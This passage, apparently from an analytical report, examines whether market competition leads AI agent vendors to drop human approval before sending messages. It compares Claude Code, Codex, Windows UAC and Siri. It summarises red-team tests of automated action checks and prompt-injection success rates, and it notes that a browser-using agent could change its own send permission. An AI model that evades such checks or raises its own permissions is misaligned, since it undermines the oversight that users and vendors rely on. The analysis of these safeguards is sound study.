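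Suppose that a million people use the two agents, half with each vendor, and that each user brings in $10 of profit a month. If only one vendor stops requiring approval, 100,000 people switch to it. The monthly profits are then as follows.

| | Vendor B keeps approval | Vendor B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A keeps approval | A $5 million, B $5 million | A $4 million, B $6 million |
| Vendor A drops approval | A $6 million, B $4 million | A $5 million, B $5 million |

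A earns $1 million more by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both drop it. Neither ends up with more customers, and the customers are worse off.

Liability can change this. Suppose sending without approval costs a vendor some amount per user each month in damages, refunds or complaints. If that cost is below $1.67, both vendors still drop approval, although both would earn more if neither did. Above $2, both keep it. Between those figures, neither vendor wants to drop approval first, but each would drop it if the other did, so one vendor could change the whole market.

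Those sums are small compared with the harm. In this example, dropping approval adds about $576 of damage per user over 30 days, so a vendor that had to pay even 0.4 percent of that damage would keep approval. But liability can also lead vendors to keep approval prompts that waste users' time. If the average bad message cost $100 instead of $300, users would gain about $108 a month from dropping approval. A vendor liable for 2 percent of the damage would still keep approval, unless it could charge users for the time they would save without it.

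Publicized failures raise p̂, users' estimate of how often a draft is bad. The user above would prefer approval once she thought that more than one draft in 960 was bad, and the vendor that kept approval would then gain customers. But her estimate would have to rise more than fivefold, and a single story about someone else's agent may not be enough. A frightening story could also make people distrust an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

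An automated check can make the race harmless. If the check catches a share a of bad drafts, replacing the user's review with it adds p × (c − a) × D of damage per message. Once the check catches more than the user did, each vendor that copies the other saves its customers time and protects them better. Even a check that catches somewhat less than the user can leave her better off, because she saves time. If each mistake does $300 of damage, a check that catches 38 percent of bad drafts would be enough to replace a user who catches 80 percent. If the user caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, she would gain from dropping approval even without a check. For email, then, whether the race harms users depends on how many wrong dates and wrong recipients the check catches.

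The model also requires each vendor to treat all its customers alike, but real vendors can offer a setting. An option to skip approval attracts impatient users without driving cautious ones away, so competition should produce options before it changes defaults. People who never open the settings are unlikely to change vendors over a default. New users may be an exception, because someone who sees five approval cards on her first day could decide that the agent is tiresome before she learns she can turn them off.

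### What the August launches show about copying

Anthropic and OpenAI added new ways to send messages two days apart in August 2026, Anthropic for Gmail and OpenAI for Apple's Messages app. Both still required approval by default but let users waive it. Two days is too short for either company to have built its feature in response to the other's. Anthropic may have been catching up with ChatGPT, which had been able to send email since June, but neither company tried to win users with a looser default.

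The automated checks are slightly better evidence of copying. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent prompts and a Full Access mode in which the software enforced no rules. Frustration with the prompts drove people to Full Access.

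Anthropic gave much the same reason four months later, when it made its own check the default in Claude Code. It may have been responding to OpenAI. But two companies whose customers dislike the same prompts could choose the same remedy independently, and Trębacz and colleagues describe a problem that Anthropic could see in its own records.

More than a month after Anthropic began changing the default for email, ChatGPT still normally asks before sending it. OpenAI calls Auto-review a safer default for coding agents, but users of the ChatGPT desktop app still have to enable it. A vendor that feared losing customers over approval cards would probably want to match Anthropic, but a month is too short to conclude that OpenAI won't.

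### The reasons Anthropic gave

The timing of the change in Claude Code fits the idea that Anthropic changed the default to match what users were already doing. By June, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had given it some standing permission, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, a majority would have done so before the new default began in August.

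But Anthropic did more than adopt its users' settings. Auto mode sets aside the broadest permissions users had granted, so some people got more review than they had chosen. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the check needs. If it had only wanted to please users who disliked prompts, it could have removed the prompts without adding a check and avoided that expense.

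The third explanation, learning from tests, accounts for these choices better. Anthropic tested the check for several months before changing the default, and revised the check based on the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the check, so the figures don't estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

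The reason most closely tied to sales was output. Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted Auto mode, its users submitted about 25 percent more code changes for colleagues to review. These users had chosen the mode, so they may already have been more productive or had more suitable work. More submissions also don't mean that the code was worth more. Still, the figure gives a manager a reason to buy. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles that Anthropic published the same day, gives another when it claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

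Anthropic also compared its product with OpenAI's. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in Auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. This comparison is the clearest sign of rivalry in the announcement, and the two companies were competing to look safer.

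The comparison provides little evidence about whether Auto mode should replace approval. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without approval prompts or a check, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the models. OpenAI's check had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate from 19.03 percent in Full Access to 5.83 percent. Anthropic adds that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review the week before.

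### Customers who wanted fewer prompts, except for messages

Anthropic's customers give some independent support for its account of user habits, although Anthropic selected them. According to Anthropic, prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, to bypass permission checks entirely. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built his own substitute before Auto mode existed. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90 percent automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person in Slack. Nuro's engineers hated watching for prompts, but the company considered skipping them altogether too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

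The same customers still approve messages themselves. Zhou uses Auto mode for all the code he writes, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, made only one adjustment to Auto mode, which was to stop it from approving Slack messages or emails. He told Vorwerck that he doesn't like Claude "to just act on my behalf" when he is communicating with another person.

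Anthropic publicized two customers, both engineers, who kept an approval step for messages to other people. Eleven weeks later, it announced a default that removed that step for many subscribers. The default therefore didn't simply follow those customers' habits, though two engineers can't represent everyone who uses Claude for email.

Of the three explanations, learning from tests fits the change in Claude Code best, and user habits fit it nearly as well. None fits the change for email well. Anthropic hasn't published a record of how its users treat email prompts or a test of the check on ordinary email. Anthropic says it used the coding findings to strengthen Auto mode in all its products, and it may have email data that it hasn't released. A fourth explanation is that it may have wanted one mode that works the same way everywhere. It may also have feared losing users to always-on agents,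 but nothing it has published confirms this.

### How Microsoft reduced the prompts in Windows

Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control, a Windows Vista feature that asked for approval before a program or a user made a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. In *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, acknowledged that people found the prompts frustrating and that some expert users had switched them off.

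The usage data resemble Claude Code's. Users with administrator rights approved 89 percent of prompts in Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit, but as with Claude Code, the approval rate alone doesn't prove this.

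The prompts embarrassed software makers into writing programs that didn't need full control of the computer, a benefit with no clear equivalent in email. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008, and the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent. Approval screens for emails may show the vendor an agent's bad drafts, but they don't put the same pressure on thousands of outside developers.

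Microsoft changed the default in Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows would still ask when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves. Users who preferred Vista's behavior could restore it. One complaint Fathi quoted came from a user tired of confirming what he or she had just told the computer to do, and the new default addressed that complaint. An equivalent default for an email agent would send a reply the tenant had asked for but stop before sending one she hadn't, a distinction Anthropic's email default doesn't make.

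Microsoft tested the change before settling on it. *Update on UAC*, by the Microsoft executive DeVaan, describes an experiment in which one group of ordinary users of an early version of Windows 7 had the old rule and another had the new one. People became irritated when a session had more than two prompts, as about one in 7 did under the old rule and one in 24 under the new one. Rates of malware (harmful software) did not differ meaningfully between the groups. DeVaan did not give the size of the groups or the length of the test, so the test may have been too small or too short to detect a modest difference. He promised more data from a broader trial.

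This test's design is more useful to vendors of email agents than that of most of the Claude Code evidence, because it compared what happened to people under two defaults instead of counting how many dangerous prompts they caught. A vendor could run a similar test for email by assigning defaults at random and then counting corrections, apologies and complaints.

There is also some evidence of competitive pressure. Fathi mentioned a television commercial about the prompts, and a reader who sold Microsoft products commented under the company's announcement that one customer wanted to switch to Apple because of the prompts. A single anonymous comment can't show that Microsoft was losing many customers. Computerworld reported that Microsoft had reduced the prompts before it launched Vista because people disliked them, which suggests that complaints were enough to persuade the company without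 a rival's example.

Microsoft then restored one prompt because of public criticism, though no attack had been reported, and kept the rest of the new default. Testers of Windows 7 had noticed that a program could lower the prompt level without asking the user. DeVaan at first defended the design, arguing that harmful software would already have to be running on the machine. Readers objected, and in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* Microsoft promised that changing the level would itself require confirmation. Prince (2009), in *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns*, called this "something of a reversal". An email agent that can use a browser needs the same protection, or it could change its own permission to send.

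### How Apple let Siri send without confirming

Apple made a smaller change to Siri, its voice assistant. In iOS 15, Siri could read out an incoming message and take a spoken reply. It repeated the reply and asked for confirmation before sending it, unless the user had turned on "Reply Without Confirmation", according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. In September 2022, iOS 16 let users choose to have Siri send messages automatically, according to Apple's *iOS 16 is available today* (2022).

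Apple left the new option off by default. Tom's Guide's *Siri in iOS 16* adds that even with the option on, Siri waited briefly in case the user wanted to edit the message. So Apple let people skip confirmation but kept it for anyone who hadn't turned the option on, much as OpenAI did with text messages four years later.

Siri's users also gave up much less control than an agent's users do. Someone who dictates "I'll be home on Thursday" has chosen the recipient, the words and the moment, so the main risk is that Siri mishears her. An agent may choose all three. Apple's caution is more striking because it kept confirmation as the default even for messages that people had composed themselves. Apple didn't publish its reasons, and its decision doesn't show whether it felt pressure from rivals.

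### Why purchases kept their approval

ChatGPT Wallet suggests that competition does not remove confirmation from everything an agent does. Since it launched in November, users have had to approve every purchase with a biometric check. Wallet also gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino-language edition of the company's release notes.

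*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States on December 2, purchases still needed the user's approval. OpenAI kept this rule while competing hard. Meta and Anthropic had their own always-on agents, and OpenAI had just made dots available to Plus subscribers at no extra cost.

All three explanations are consistent with this, so Wallet does little to decide between them. Anthropic's Chrome extension won't make purchases in any mode, so OpenAI had no looser rule to match for purchases. Wallet was only weeks old, so its users had barely formed habits, and OpenAI had published no test of an automated check on purchases.

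Payments also have rules about who covers the loss from a mistake. OpenAI notes that Wallet users keep their card's protections for qualifying disputes. When a customer disputes a payment, the shop or the bank may have to absorb the loss, so both have an interest in proof that the customer agreed to it. A landlord who receives a mistaken promise by email has no similar dispute process, and nobody between the agent and the landlord stands to lose money over the mistake.

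### Business customers and legal responsibility

Companies have stronger reasons than individuals to keep send confirmation. An administrator who sets the rule for 500 employees will hear about the one email that offends a major client, but doesn't have to spend 15 seconds checking every draft.

Both large vendors let administrators require approval, and OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of a step that might need it. In August, Anthropic kept Auto mode optional in Claude Code for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change, but it planned to make the mode their default within about a month. Administrators therefore get notice and can reject the new default, but if they do nothing, their company eventually gets it.

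The law seems to put more pressure on companies that use agents than on those that sell them. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Act Without Asking* (Newlin, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada liable after its customer service chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. By analogy, a company would be liable if its agent emailed a client the wrong price, even if another company had supplied the agent. Instinct's terms also place responsibility on the user, since they let the agent make commitments that bind the user. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, said he still checks Claude's most sensitive work by hand because "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

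Pressure on the users of agents can still affect vendors, because cautious companies may refuse to buy. But vendors may not respond by keeping approval prompts. Nuro ruled out skipping permission checks because of security and legal concerns, and Anthropic then offered an alternative to prompts that the company could accept. For email, legal risk might similarly lead vendors to build better checks or restrict recipients instead of asking a person to approve every message.

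Vendors have so far had little reason to fear that unapproved messages will lose them customers. Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected her email from Instinct, yet investors valued the company four times as highly about five weeks later. No vendor has reported losing many customers over unapproved messages. There is just as little public evidence that customers leave because an agent asks for approval too often, so a vendor that removes approval to keep its users is also guessing.

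### Vendors that sell approval or add it back

Some smaller vendors present approval as a selling point. Viktor, an agent that works in Slack and Microsoft Teams, shows the user every action before taking it. Newlin, writing for the company, lists five publicized failures, including Air Canada's chatbot and the deletion of Summer Yue's email, and blames them all on the lack of human review. The argument suits an agent that drafts email better than it suits the chatbots on the list, which would lose most of their purpose if an employee had to approve each answer. Newlin also claims that review eliminates this whole category of failure, which assumes that people read what they approve.

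Even the company behind Viktor doesn't expect users to keep approving the agent's messages. Newlin describes a user who sees 15 correct weekly reports in a row and then lets Viktor post them unchecked. Fifteen successes are weak evidence, because an agent that got 18 percent of its reports wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing such a run. The business software company this+that offers something similar for customer email. Its article *AI should earn the right to hit send* (Reynar, 2026) advises companies to approve every reply at first, then hand over the kinds of reply that the AI keeps getting right. This is more careful than giving a single permission for all email, because a good record on price quotes doesn't show that the AI can handle complaints.

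Judging by these companies, competition can reward caution, at least when a customer first starts using an agent. But they are smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and a small vendor can survive by serving the minority of people who want to approve everything. A company with many millions of users may lose more by annoying the rest.

Glean, which sells AI agents to companies, changed a default in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Its agents used to immediately carry out write actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, they now pause for approval by default in its web app. Glean cites no incident, so the change may reflect customers' requests or its own caution.

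The new default has gaps. An agent's builder can exempt individual steps, and scheduled agents can take some approved types of action without a confirmation panel. For emails created through Google or Microsoft, the user sees which app the agent will use and a short description of the plan, but can't edit the text there before clicking "Allow". This prompt might help the user stop an unwanted email, but it would be less help in catching a wrong date.

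Vendors have seldom restored send confirmation after an incident. The clearest example is Sage, which responded by reviewing messages from the AI Village's agents to new contacts, but Sage is a nonprofit running an experiment and has no subscribers to lose. The company behind Instinct blocked some actions after Stanton's complaint but didn't say publicly which ones. If incidents reliably led vendors to restore approval, there should be more examples from companies that sell agents, although agents have been sending messages for only a short time.

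### Rules that apply to every vendor

A vendor that keeps approval while its rivals drop it risks losing impatient users. A rule that binds all vendors removes that risk. Companies that control the software that agents run on could make such a rule, and Apple has done something close to it. By default, Siri asks the user before it passes a question to ChatGPT, and OpenAI can't remove that step to win users because Apple controls it. According to OpenAI, the user can turn that confirmation off, but Siri will always ask before it sends ChatGPT a file.

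Gmail has no equivalent rule for each message once the user has let Claude send mail. Google could require a confirmation in Gmail itself whenever an agent writes to someone for the first time. The tenant would have to confirm a message to a new plumber but not one to her landlord, and no outside agent could gain an advantage by skipping the step. But Google also sells its own AI assistant, so rivals would want to know whether the same rule applied to it.
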